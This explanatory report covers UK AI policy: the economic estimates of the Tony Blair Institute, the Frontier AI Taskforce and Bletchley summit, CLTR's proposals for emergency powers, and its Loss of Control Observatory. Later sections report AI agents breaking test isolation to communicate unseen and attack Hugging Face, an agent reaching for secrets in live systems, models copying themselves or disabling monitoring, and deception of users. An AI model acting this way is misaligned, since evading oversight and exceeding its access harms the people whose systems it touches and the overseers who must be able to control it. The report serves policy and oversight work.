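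| Share of freed time recovered | Lower pay costs (£bn a year) | Running costs (£bn a year) | Net saving (£bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41 | 4 | 37 |
| 50% | 20.5 | 4 | 16.5 |
| 25% | 10.25 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 4 | 0.1 |

Halving the share recovered cuts the net saving by more than half, and if the share is just under 10%, the programme only breaks even. TBI tested different costs and speeds of introduction and found that the net benefit was only somewhat sensitive to them, but the share recovered could easily matter more.

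A low share is quite possible. If AI saves each of six school secretaries in six different schools an hour a day, that adds up to most of a full-time post, but each school still needs its secretary. A large tax office could make the saving, because its managers can share out the remaining work among fewer people. Unrecovered time still has some value if staff do their jobs better, but it doesn't save the Treasury money.

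### National income by 2050

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (November 2024) extends the method to private companies. It estimates that AI could save 23.8% of private-sector working time, and uses this figure to project how much larger the economy would be in 2050 with AI than without it. The estimate relies on GPT-4's judgements and so shares their weaknesses. The projection also depends on assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI, what it costs, how many workers they dismiss and how soon new kinds of work appear.

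| Scenario | Delay before new work appears | Jobs displaced | Peak rise in unemployment | Gain in GDP by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeze: slow, costly adoption | 10 years | 800,000 | 400,000 | 5% |
| Tailwind: TBI's best guess | 5 years | Nearly 1.5 million | 340,000 | 11% |
| Jet stream: fast adoption, quick new jobs | 3 years | 1.5 million | 290,000 | 14% |
| Whirlwind: fast adoption, slow new jobs | 10 years | 3 million | 1.5 million | 14% |

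The best guess of 11% is worth more than £300 billion a year in today's terms, though the gain by 2030 would be less than 0.5% of GDP. Higher productivity accounts for 8 of the 11 points, and the extra investment it encourages accounts for the other 3. For the gain to reach 11%, 90% of firms must be using AI effectively by 2050, and AI must do its share of the work for about 70% less than people would cost. Firms must also keep most of the staff whose time AI saves, so that only a quarter of the time saved leads to redundancies.

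TBI's confidence about unemployment depends largely on the second column, the time new kinds of work take to appear. In earlier waves of technology, this took about ten years. TBI's best guess assumed five, because new technologies now spread faster. That may be right, but faster adoption could just as well destroy old jobs more quickly than it creates new ones. With fast adoption and the historical delay, the model produces the whirlwind scenario, in which unemployment roughly doubles to almost 3 million. TBI did not think this particularly likely.

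The projections also leave out artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. TBI excluded it because it would be highly disruptive and because forecasters then thought it was decades away. That timeline and GPT-4's assessment of what AI could do in 2024 have held up least well. Both suggest that TBI may have underestimated the time AI could save, but they also make its mild forecast for jobs harder to trust.

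TBI proposed a personal savings account, called a LIFESPAN fund, for workers who lose their jobs. Employers would enrol staff automatically, and employer and employee would each pay in at least 1% of salary. After two years in work, a person who lost a job could withdraw up to two-thirds of the previous year's income. But two years of minimum payments would add up to only about 4% of a year's salary, or two weeks' pay. At that rate, ignoring investment returns and pay rises, saving two-thirds of a year's income would take 33 years. The fund might help someone made redundant late in a career, but it would do little for a young administrator, whose job TBI considered among the most exposed to AI.

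### From leading in research to leading in adoption

In 2023 Blair and Hague still hoped to put Britain at the cutting edge of AI research. By 2025 Jakob Mökander, then TBI's director of science and technology policy, thought Britain had little chance of competing with America and China in developing AI. He wanted it to lead the world in using AI instead, as reported in Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. This made dependence on foreign suppliers a more pressing issue, and TBI addressed it in a February 2026 paper on AI sovereignty.

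It also made public opinion more important, since people can refuse to use a technology they distrust. TBI polled more than 3,700 adults in 2025 and found that 38% saw AI mainly as an economic risk and 20% as an opportunity. TBI urged ministers to make winning public trust a priority.

TBI's September 2026 report, *Leading in the Age of AI*, extends the argument from housing services to the prime minister's office. Its author, Keegan McBride, TBI's director of science and technology, wants governments to stop running small trials and build AI into the way they make decisions. According to The National, the report proposes a unit at the centre of government that would use AI to spot threats and simulate the effects of a policy before ministers committed to it. Departments would share data through secure systems and keep a common record of past decisions and their lessons.

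A minister who wanted to change a benefit could then see which families might lose money before announcing the change. This would be useful if the simulation were accurate, but people's responses to a new rule are the hardest effects to predict, and they often decide whether a policy works. The proposal also closely resembles the products that the Incubator is reportedly developing, which is a good reason to want evidence from outside TBI that such tools improve decisions.

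McBride's main safeguard is that AI would inform leaders, while people would still make the decisions and bear democratic responsibility for them. The Tony Blair Institute's own 2024 labour-market report gives some reason to doubt this safeguard. It cites a study in which people overseeing an automated system were less likely to correct its recommendations when these contained large errors. A minister who has an hour to decide and a forecast that looks certain may not do any better.

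The report came out as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was calling for a slowdown in the development of frontier AI. *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Blair acknowledged the dangers but warned governments not to give in to a "techlash", since slower adoption could leave their countries poorer. A country can make more use of existing models while companies slow down work on new ones, so the two men were not quite contradicting each other. In 2023 Blair and Hague had suggested that Sentinel might help to coordinate a slowdown as superintelligent systems came within reach. But a government that had rebuilt its services around AI, and was counting on each new model to save more money, would find it harder to support a slowdown.

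## What part did these organisations play in the Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley summit?

Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on AI in April 2023, two months before Blair and Hague proposed their Sentinel laboratory. The taskforce had £100 million and was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large models that developers adapt to many uses. By November it had become the AI Safety Institute, and Britain had hosted the first global summit on AI safety. CLTR and the Turing took part in these events, and TBI had published a similar plan, but it is much harder to show that any of the three caused a government decision.

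### Building the Taskforce

The Taskforce's original mission covered new uses for AI in the public sector and stronger British capabilities as well as research on AI safety, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Industry and national security heavyweights to power UK’s Frontier AI Taskforce*. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reports that Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, became chair in June. The job was unpaid, and he agreed to sell shares in AI companies to avoid conflicts of interest.

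Hogarth found one researcher with frontier AI experience at DSIT, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of it and had paused his doctorate to join in April. Hogarth decided to measure progress by the total years his researchers had spent on frontier AI. In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at more than 50 years, and by the second report, on 30 October, it was 150.

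Total years of experience is a crude measure, since one person with ten years counts as much as ten people with one year each, and it doesn't show whether the team can test a model. The headcount was still small. On 12 September, Hogarth told the inquiry behind the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) that he had ten people with real frontier expertise and that recruits could earn ten times as much in the private sector.

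The September report also announced the new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and an advisory board with seven members:

| Member | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Pioneer of deep learning and head of Mila, the Montreal institute |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI follow human intentions |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
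| Matt Collins | Deputy national security adviser |
| Alex van Someren | Chief scientific adviser for national security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | GP and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | Sunak's joint representative for the summit |

Ollie Ilott, who now runs the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, came from Downing Street to be director.

By the end of October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had 11 research partners. ARC Evals tested whether models could copy themselves and operate without human help, and Apollo Research looked for models that deceive their users. Trail of Bits worked on cyber security. The others were Advai, the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, OpenMined, RAND and Redwood Research.

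CLTR, TBI and the Turing were not among these partners, and none had a staff member on the board. Hogarth wanted people who could test models, which easily explains the absence of CLTR and TBI, since they mainly write policy. The Turing's absence is harder to explain because it employs AI researchers.

The team also needed access to the models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised early and deep access in June, but by 30 October Hogarth's staff were still working with them to secure it and had no legal power to insist on it.

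### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The Taskforce opened it with ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Donelan told the UK Parliament afterwards that 28 governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories included the United States and China.

The signatories agreed that AI poses significant risks that need action, and that they would work together on them. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI and to develop their own policies in proportion to those risks. The Declaration has no legal force and doesn't require any state to pass a law, test a model or stop a company from releasing one.

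Other agreements at the summit were more practical. Governments backed a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, chaired by Bengio, to summarise existing research without recommending policies. South Korea would host another summit six months later. Leading companies published their safety policies and agreed to let governments test models early. These promises were voluntary too, but outsiders could check whether the companies had kept them.

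### How the Taskforce became an institute

Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute the week before the summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out three functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information with governments, companies and the public. The Taskforce's researchers became the Institute's first staff, and Hogarth stayed as chair. The Taskforce's other two tasks, on public services and British capabilities, stayed with policy officials in the department.

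The Institute would test for abilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society such as bias, weaknesses in a system's safeguards, and signs that people might lose control of it. It was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe. Developers would still decide whether to release their models. Ministers promised to maintain the Institute's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money.

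Recruitment continued after the conversion. In its fourth progress report, the AI Safety Institute (2024) counted more than 30 technical researchers.

### What CLTR contributed

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) as a confirmed attendee, and CLTR's *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events* reports that Jess Whittlestone attended the first day. CLTR's biosecurity staff also joined a workshop that DSIT held with the Royal Society.

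CLTR's most specific contribution was to *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a government report for the summit that described nine practices for AI companies. CLTR contributed to and reviewed some parts, especially those on what companies should report about their models and how they should share information and govern risk. Janjeva and colleagues had recommended similar reporting in their briefing that August. CLTR staff worked on both documents, so they probably influenced those passages. But the report was about 50 pages long, and CLTR did not claim to have originated any of the nine practices.

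Whittlestone also spent one day a week on secondment to DSIT, advising on regulation. CLTR therefore had access to the officials who were deciding what rules to propose. The Taskforce was part of the same department, but the secondment is not evidence that CLTR helped to design it.

The Taskforce more closely resembles *Future Proof*, which in 2021 recommended that the government track AI progress and recruit technical experts. Those two proposals would have cost about £2 million a year, a small fraction of the Taskforce's budget. By 2023 the release of ChatGPT had given ministers their own reasons to want such experts, so the resemblance is weak evidence that CLTR influenced the Taskforce. Jade Leung had helped with the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, but she joined the Taskforce only in October 2023, when it was about four months old, so she could have brought those ideas to its later work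 but not to its creation.

CLTR criticised the results despite its access. Its staff warned that tests work best when testers know what they are looking for, and so can miss dangers that nobody has imagined. They wanted governments to tell companies what safe development required, whereas the summit had mostly asked companies for their own answers. CLTR continued to work for DSIT into 2024, when it wrote a brief on how frontier developers should govern risk, according to its *Our Work*.

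### Why the government did not give the job to the Turing

Before the summit, the Turing was one of six organisations that worked with the government on events to gather opinions, and it hosted one of them, as UKTN's *UK unveils AI events ahead of safety summit* (2023) reported. It was also on the summit's attendee list. Alexander Babuta, the director of its security centre, CETaS, was one of eight experts who commented on the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). The experts only gave comments, and the paper did not claim to represent their views.

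Britain already had a national institute for AI when ministers set up a new team to study the most advanced AI. In making the case for the team, Hogarth argued that companies should not be "marking their own homework", and DSIT said that only governments could test for national security risks, because the work required very sensitive knowledge.

The Turing could have checked the companies' work as an outsider, so the argument about independence does not rule it out. The argument about secrecy is not decisive either. Jean Innes, the Turing's incoming chief executive, told the Lords that it was MI5's first public partner, so it could evidently work with the intelligence agencies. She still supported the Taskforce, arguing that companies had such large budgets for staff and chips that the government could not tackle AI in its usual way. When a peer raised the growing criticism of the Turing's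 direction, she rejected it.

Control and speed probably mattered more. Hogarth said his main aim was to build state capacity by hiring experts into government. He reported to both Sunak and Donelan, and could change the team's priorities within weeks. The Turing was a separate charity with many university partners, and its public money came through a research council. Blair and Hague had given a harsher reason to look elsewhere, saying the Turing had failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge. DSIT's paper on the new institute did not repeat this criticism, and named the Turing among the bodies whose research on AI's social effects the institute would build on.

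Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had sat on the government's AI Council, argued to the Lords against starting afresh. He supported the Taskforce but felt "a little annoyed" to hear that the government lacked expertise, since he had advised it for seven years. The Taskforce's £100 million was small compared with UKRI's annual budget of roughly £7 billion. Ministers had also put £30 million into a research hub on responsible AI, and he was puzzled that investments like this got so little attention.

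Lawrence also said, drawing on his time at Amazon, that a central team of specialists can bring new expertise into an organisation quickly but struggles to spread it. Staff who work alongside the people with a problem build deep expertise more slowly but are better at using it. The Taskforce was a central team, which suited model testing better than public services. The public services part of its mission stayed in DSIT when the researchers left to form the institute.

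### How closely the institute resembled Sentinel

TBI was not on the list of confirmed attendees at Bletchley. The government held a roundtable before the summit with think tanks it did not name, so TBI may have contributed there. Faculty, which co-wrote a 2024 report with TBI, was a Taskforce partner and attended the summit, but that does not show that TBI had any role in 2023.

The case for TBI's influence therefore depends on how much the new institute had in common with Sentinel:

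| Feature | Sentinel, as Blair and Hague proposed it | The Taskforce and AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Test frontier models, study how they reach answers, find ways to contain them | Test advanced models, do safety research, share findings |
| Access to models | Voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory later | Voluntary |
| Use of results | Sent to a new British regulator | Shared with governments and companies; no new regulator |
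| International role | Core of an international regulator within five years | Support for Bengio's report and cooperation with other countries |
| Money | Benchmark of about £1 billion a year | £100 million to start with |
| Freedom from Whitehall rules | Essential for hiring and spending | Normal Treasury controls and DSIT rules on appointments |
| Leadership | Technical expert, such as the head of a company laboratory | Investor as chair, Oxford academic Yarin Gal as research director |

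The Taskforce's daily work was similar to that of the laboratory Blair and Hague had proposed, but its powers and resources were very different. They had argued that a laboratory too small to matter globally would be worse than none. Even if the Taskforce had spent its whole £100 million in a year, it would have had only a tenth of the funding they used as a benchmark, so by their test the government should not have built it.

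The dates also suggest that TBI did not prompt the Taskforce. The government had announced it and its funding before the June report came out, and Blair and Hague wrote about it as something that already existed. They could still have influenced what happened next. They wanted the Taskforce to report directly to the prime minister, and Hogarth did report to Sunak, though jointly with Donelan. But he took up the job within about two weeks of their report, which left very little time for it to change his terms. TBI and the government were more likely responding to the same events, and to some of the same people. Blair and Hague had thanked Whittlestone for her help, so even an idea in TBI's report may not have started at TBI.

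### Who was missing from Bletchley

Critics complained that the organisers had neglected civil society, meaning charities, unions and campaign groups, and had favoured future dangers over the harm that AI was already doing. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, made a similar point about the Taskforce in September, telling Hogarth that his board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. He replied that he would start with cyber and biological attacks, because experts were warning of them, and appoint more advisers later. He said that Stokes-Lampard, the GP, could speak for patients.

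Before the summit, the Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, organised a joint public letter of protest. nen.press' *Experts convene for day one of first global AI Safety Summit* lists Amnesty International, Liberty and the main American union federation among the signatories, along with individuals linked to the Turing, which was an official partner of the summit. Tech Monitor reported concern that big technology companies would shape the agenda, and journalists were also asking about AI safety groups' funders.

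The attendee list supports some of this criticism. It has 46 entries under academia and civil society, more than the 40 or so companies and industry bodies, but most of the 46 are universities, learned societies and research institutes. The 46 also include several critics of the industry, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed the letter and had places at the summit. No trade union was on the list, although jobs were among the public's main worries about AI.

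Clifford said there would be only about 100 attendees because Bletchley Park was small and he wanted a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the government would invite people who had already thought about the subject, and that others could contribute beforehand. Topics would include election disruption and global inequality as well as catastrophic risks.

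The UK government's summary of pre-summit engagement (*AI Safety Summit*, 2023) lists 24 events, with ministers at most of them. Participants raised bias, job losses, online abuse and the power of large companies. CLTR's staff also went to the AI Fringe, a separate series of public events during the week of the summit, and reported more agreement than disagreement about the risks of AI and what to do about them.

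But the government held these events after it had set the summit's five objectives, so participants could add to the discussion without changing its subject. The British Academy held its official roundtable in private on 12 October, less than three weeks before the summit. Keeping the summit small was a reasonable way to get American and Chinese officials to agree on a text, but it does not explain why unions had no seat, since adding one would have barely increased the summit's size.

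The government also said the new institute would study bias and disinformation as well as more extreme risks. But 15 months later, in February 2025, Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute to reflect a focus on crime and national security, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

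## What powers would Britain need in an AI emergency?

CLTR's three lines of defence gave every risk an owner in government, but an owner can do little in a crisis without some power over the companies that run the models. CLTR addressed this problem in *Preparing for AI security incidents*, published on 30 September 2025, during Labour's annual conference. In it, Tommy Shaffer Shane, CLTR's director of AI policy, made 34 proposals that he hoped ministers would put in the AI bill, which Labour had promised the year before but not yet produced.

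Shaffer Shane started from a gloomier position than CLTR had in 2023, when it suggested that government register AI developers and perhaps license them. He told TIME that emergency preparedness meant accepting that such controls would not come, and that companies would release more dangerous models more widely than he would like. He and Jess Whittlestone had already argued from the premise that models "could be widely proliferated within a few years", a line quoted in *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*. A government that wants American investment will find preparedness easier to accept than licensing, but choosing it instead means giving up the chance to stop a dangerous model before release, when stopping it is easiest.

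### The four parts of the plan

Shaffer Shane based his framework on Britain's approach to biological threats. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, sets out the framework's four objectives. Anticipation means getting information about threats from frontier AI, so that officials can assess the risks and write realistic scenarios. Prevention means that government and companies manage known threats in proportion to the danger. Preparation means regularly testing how the whole of society would respond, with the leading AI companies taking part. Response means giving ministers strong legal powers to make companies act quickly during an acute incident.

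Much of this needs no new law. Officials could write the national AI Security Strategy that Shaffer Shane also wanted, and run exercises with any company willing to come. The gap he identified in the law concerns three things that ministers might need to do in a crisis:

- obtain information from AI companies
- direct what the companies do
- restrict access to a model, if necessary

He also wanted AI companies to have a permanent duty to report serious incidents. CLTR's earlier proposal for incident reporting covered bias, failures in public services and harm from AI therapists as well as misuse, according to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*. The 2025 version is narrower and more urgent, since it is meant to let government respond during an incident.

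Without these powers, ministers depend largely on companies' voluntary promises. Shaffer Shane thought that in a disaster ministers would turn to laws 20 or 50 years old and find that the levers were "not really attached to anything".

### What the Civil Contingencies Act allows

The most important of those older laws is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which covers emergencies of every kind. Under the Act, an emergency includes any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare in Britain by disrupting communications, transport, health services, or supplies of energy, water or money. War and terrorism also count if they threaten serious damage to national security, and the event can take place abroad. An AI-assisted attack that blacked out a region would easily qualify.

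Once an emergency has begun or is about to begin, the King can make emergency regulations on the advice of ministers. A senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. Regulations are allowed only if the need is urgent, existing law is too slow or might be too weak, and the regulations are proportionate. Within those limits, they can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can.

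So all three of the powers CLTR describes exist on paper. Ministers could make regulations ordering an AI company to hand over its records, suspend certain accounts or withdraw a model from British users. Whittaker quotes the claim that the government lacks "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", which is too strong if taken literally.

The more modest claim that the powers are not ready for use is much better supported. Emergency regulations can't require companies to report anything in ordinary times, and a worrying result in a company's own tests would probably not amount to an emergency. In an emergency, officials would have to write rules for a technology that few of them understand, and Shaffer Shane thinks that government may need action "within hours". Officials could partly address this by drafting the regulations in advance, without involving Parliament.

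Other weaknesses need legislation. The regulations can create offences, but the maximum prison sentence is three months, which would do little to deter executives who live in California. British courts presume that a law does not apply to conduct abroad unless Parliament has made clear that it does. The 2004 Act doesn't mention foreign AI companies, so a company with no British office would have a good argument for ignoring an order. A new Act could state explicitly that it covers such companies.

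Covid-19 is a discouraging precedent. Ministers did not use the emergency powers in the 2004 Act, relying instead on public health law and the Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed in under a week. Although that was very fast for legislation, a cyber attack would require a much faster response.

The 2004 Act also requires councils, the police, health bodies and utilities to plan for emergencies and share information in ordinary times. These duties don't cover AI companies. Ministers can add them by order, but the duties were designed to help bodies such as councils and water companies work together, and would be a poor way to learn what a frontier model can do.

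Other laws cover parts of the problem. Since 2018, operators of essential services have had to tell their regulator about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours. Financial firms have their own reporting duties, as Chambers' *Crisis Management 2025* (2025) explains. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the authorities demand communications data from telecoms companies, including some abroad, but it is meant for investigations and would not let a minister withdraw an AI model. CLTR wants duties on the company whose model helped to carry out an attack, whereas the existing reporting duties fall on the likely victims.

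### An attack on the electricity network

Suppose a criminal group outside Britain wants to black out part of northern England. It pays for access to an AI model that an American company runs on American servers. It uses the model to find an unknown flaw in the software that controls the region's substations, and to help write a program that exploits it.

| Stage | Under existing law | With CLTR's proposals |
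|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | AISI may learn that the model can find such flaws, if the company lets it test | The company must also report serious incidents, such as an earlier attack that used the model |
| Prevention | The electricity company must secure its network; the AI company largely chooses its own safeguards | The AI company also faces requirements or incentives to manage known risks |
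| Preparation | Officials and the electricity company rehearse a blackout; the AI company joins if it likes | Regular exercises include the AI company and test what it could switch off, and how fast |
| Response | Ministers ask the AI company for help, or start writing emergency regulations | Ministers order it to hand over records and suspend the attackers' accounts |

The proposals would change the response most, but how much depends on the company. If the company wants to help, a phone call achieves as much as an order. An order matters when its lawyers worry about customers' privacy, or when its managers deny that their model was involved and don't want to lose the business.

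Restricting access, the most dramatic of the three powers, would do the least good here. The attackers are abroad, so they could keep using the model after Britain blocked it, but British engineers who relied on it to repair the network could not. Closing the attackers' accounts would help, but only the AI company can do that. If the attackers had downloaded an open model and run it on their own machines, there would be no accounts to close, and Britain would have to rely on the electricity company's defences and on hospitals having working generators.

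A power to restrict access makes more sense when the trouble is inside Britain, for example if many hospitals used the same AI agent and it began to corrupt patients' records. Ministers could then stop the harm by cutting off access to the agent, provided the hospitals could manage without it.

Some preparation works wherever a model is hosted. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). This simple advice does little for people who struggle to open one account, but a second account would still work if the AI company refused to respond.

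### When there is no attacker

In a loss of control, the AI system itself is the source of the danger, and government may have no suspect to pursue. Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND (2025) treated this as a problem for emergency planners in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warning that critical failures in advanced models could disrupt essential services and the infrastructure that connects them.

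CLTR's *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*, published on 3 February 2026, addresses the same problem. The day before, CLTR had introduced its Loss of Control Observatory, a prototype for detecting worrying autonomous behaviour in real use. Both appear in CLTR's list of its work, which Longterm Wiki's *AI* reproduces. To govern the risk of loss of control, the state has to decide who is responsible for it, what should trigger action and what companies must report.

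Parliament was already discussing who was responsible for AI risk. Later that month a Cabinet Office minister, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told an MP that the National Risk Register treated AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a medium- to long-term challenge. DSIT kept a separate AI risk register that included loss of control. When an MP asked how departments coordinated their preparations, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that many experts took the possibility seriously and pointed to AISI's research. Research helps government anticipate an emergency, but responding to one also requires someone with the authority to give orders.

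CLTR's three lines of defence would make one minister the owner. Narayan has been the natural owner since DSIT was broken up in July 2026, because AI strategy and AISI moved to the centre of government. He could not run the whole response from there. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, said in evidence published by UK Parliament that individual departments hold the statutory powers, and that he saw a great risk in concentrating everything in one place. If a runaway system damaged the electricity network, the energy department would deal with the power companies, the culture department would be responsible for cyber policy and AISI would understand the model. The central owner's main job would be to get these three to work together.

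Deciding when emergency powers could be used is harder than deciding who should hold them, because experts disagree about the danger. The House of Lords Library cites AISI's December 2025 finding that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. Nobody knows how quickly these abilities will advance or whether models would use them. Allowing ministers to act on a forecast alone would let them act almost whenever they liked, but if they had to wait for serious damage, they might act too late.

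A graded trigger would reduce this problem. Evidence that a model had copied itself without permission, or switched off its monitoring, could be enough for government to demand records and send in AISI's testers. An order to shut a system down would need stronger evidence of imminent harm, because a mistaken shutdown could stop a hospital's work, while a mistaken demand for records would take up some of a company's staff time.

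Reporting has to start before either trigger, and it depends on the company noticing that something is wrong. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test found a way to communicate. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, they exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A reporting duty would not have helped during those days because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to report, so it would need to come with a duty to monitor.

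The definition of an incident also matters. In *Cyber security*, Miller describes an AI agent at his company, HelmGuard, that tried to fetch secrets from live systems before the company's defences stopped it. No harm followed, so a law that covered only completed incidents would miss it. Miller's firm has a commercial interest in the subject, but aviation has long treated near misses as warnings, and the same reasoning applies to AI agents. The government's October 2026 plans left near-miss reporting undecided. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that a reporting duty might apply only to the victims.

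An American proposal is more demanding than CLTR's. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) recommends that companies write a "national security case" before they deploy a frontier model, and notify a government agency of incidents. The agency would then help to change the company's safety procedures. The written case would give officials something to check the company's conduct against, but requiring it before deployment is the kind of pre-release control that Shaffer Shane thought Britain was unlikely to get.

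### Can Britain give orders to foreign companies?

Most of the important AI companies are American, so an emergency power might let Britain do little more than protest. The government used a version of this argument in September 2026 against Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who had proposed a legal "kill switch" for malfunctioning models. In LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue* (2026), a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in Britain would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere.

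That is a good objection to relying on a block, as the electricity example shows, but a poor one to powers over information and conduct, which don't require Britain to turn anything off. Companies with British staff, customers and contracts also have something to lose if they defy a British minister. The government seems to have thought some reach abroad was possible, because in October it tabled a clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

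A rival proposal to CLTR's avoids the problem by targeting data centres in Britain. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told the Commons that Britain was not truly sovereign while it was "helpless to act in an AI emergency" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have allowed ministers to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them (*Alex Sobel's amendment*). Computer Weekly reports that both Labour and Conservative MPs supported it. An order to shut down a data centre in Slough is much easier to enforce than an order to a company in San Francisco, but it would not affect a model hosted in America.

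Britain only partly controls the data centres on its soil. Amro Awad, an Oxford engineer, found that foreign cloud providers own and operate most of the compute in Britain, which they manage through software called a control plane. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026) quotes his warning that the providers or their governments could make the servers unusable. In an emergency, a minister could cut the power to a data centre but would need the provider's help to stop one model and leave the rest running.

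In December 2025 CLTR also published *Securing a seat at the table*, on how Britain could gain more influence in international discussions of frontier AI. In the electricity attack, a diplomatic agreement that let British officials call their American counterparts, who can give orders to American companies, might help more than any British statute. But it would depend on the American government being willing to help that night.

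### Misuse, shutdown costs and investment

Emergency powers tempt governments to declare emergencies unnecessarily. A minister could cut off a chatbot during riots or an election campaign by claiming that it threatened security, and the courts might not review the decision until weeks later. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, makes this case about state governors. Laws written for floods and fires let many of them suspend regulations and take over private property. Cato wants lawmakers to define what triggers such powers, and limit their scope and duration, before anyone is tempted to abuse them. Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days, unless legislators extend them, but only after the governor had used the powers in the pandemic.

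British law already has most of these limits. Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. They also lapse if both Houses don't approve them within seven days of their reaching Parliament, and courts can strike them down. CLTR would confine its strongest powers to an "acute incident", which is a good start, but the term would need a definition. A new AI power without these safeguards would be more dangerous than the law it was meant to improve.

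Switching off a model can also do more harm than leaving it on. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, points out that a large organisation may run thousands of connected models and agents, so stopping them all because one has misbehaved would halt the business. It recommends cutting off the faulty agent's access to particular systems instead. This is good advice, and the power to direct companies that CLTR proposes could cover it. A minister could order a company to revoke one agent's passwords, and would need to withdraw the model only if that failed.

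Even a narrow order works only if the means to carry it out already exist. In written evidence on the cyber bill, published by Parliament, a campaign group complained that nobody was required to build a way of disabling autonomous systems before a crisis began, and that operators did not have to keep a fallback. An operator without one has a strong reason to keep a compromised system running, since the alternative is a blackout. CLTR's exercises would help, because a hospital that practised a day without its AI system would soon discover what it could not do. Someone would still have to pay for the fallback.

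On investment, CLTR argues that Britain should prepare for the consequences of AI models instead of regulating the models themselves. TIME contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which does regulate models and is accused by critics in Silicon Valley and Washington of holding back European technology. CLTR's approach would probably cost companies less from day to day, since a company with no serious incidents would have little to report. Sobel's amendment would have been more expensive for data centres, which would have had to install equipment to comply with a shutdown order.

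Investors may worry more about a rare emergency shutdown order than about routine paperwork. A data centre can cost billions of pounds, and its owner will want to know who pays if a minister closes it for a month by mistake. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers take property with or without compensation. Parliament could pass a new law guaranteeing compensation for mistaken orders, which would reassure investors and give ministers a reason to hesitate.

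## What does the Loss of Control Observatory measure?

CLTR's Loss of Control Observatory looks for AI incidents without AI companies' help, because the companies don't always notice when their systems misbehave. It collects complaints posted on X and counts how often users publish convincing evidence that an AI system has disobeyed or deceived them. This is not the same as how often AI systems do so, and most of the arguments about the Observatory's figures are about this difference.

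AISI's Challenge Fund paid for the prototype and for the drafting of the paper on its first five months. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) includes the full instructions for the AI model that judged the posts, the scoring rules and the basic search terms. This openness matters because Shaffer Shane also wrote CLTR's proposals for emergency powers, and a rising count strengthens his case for them.

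Most earlier evidence of scheming came from experiments, where a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. A contrived scenario may also show only that the model can deceive people when researchers push it to. Databases of real incidents draw heavily on news stories, so they are more likely to record a death than a deleted database, and a case can take weeks to appear.

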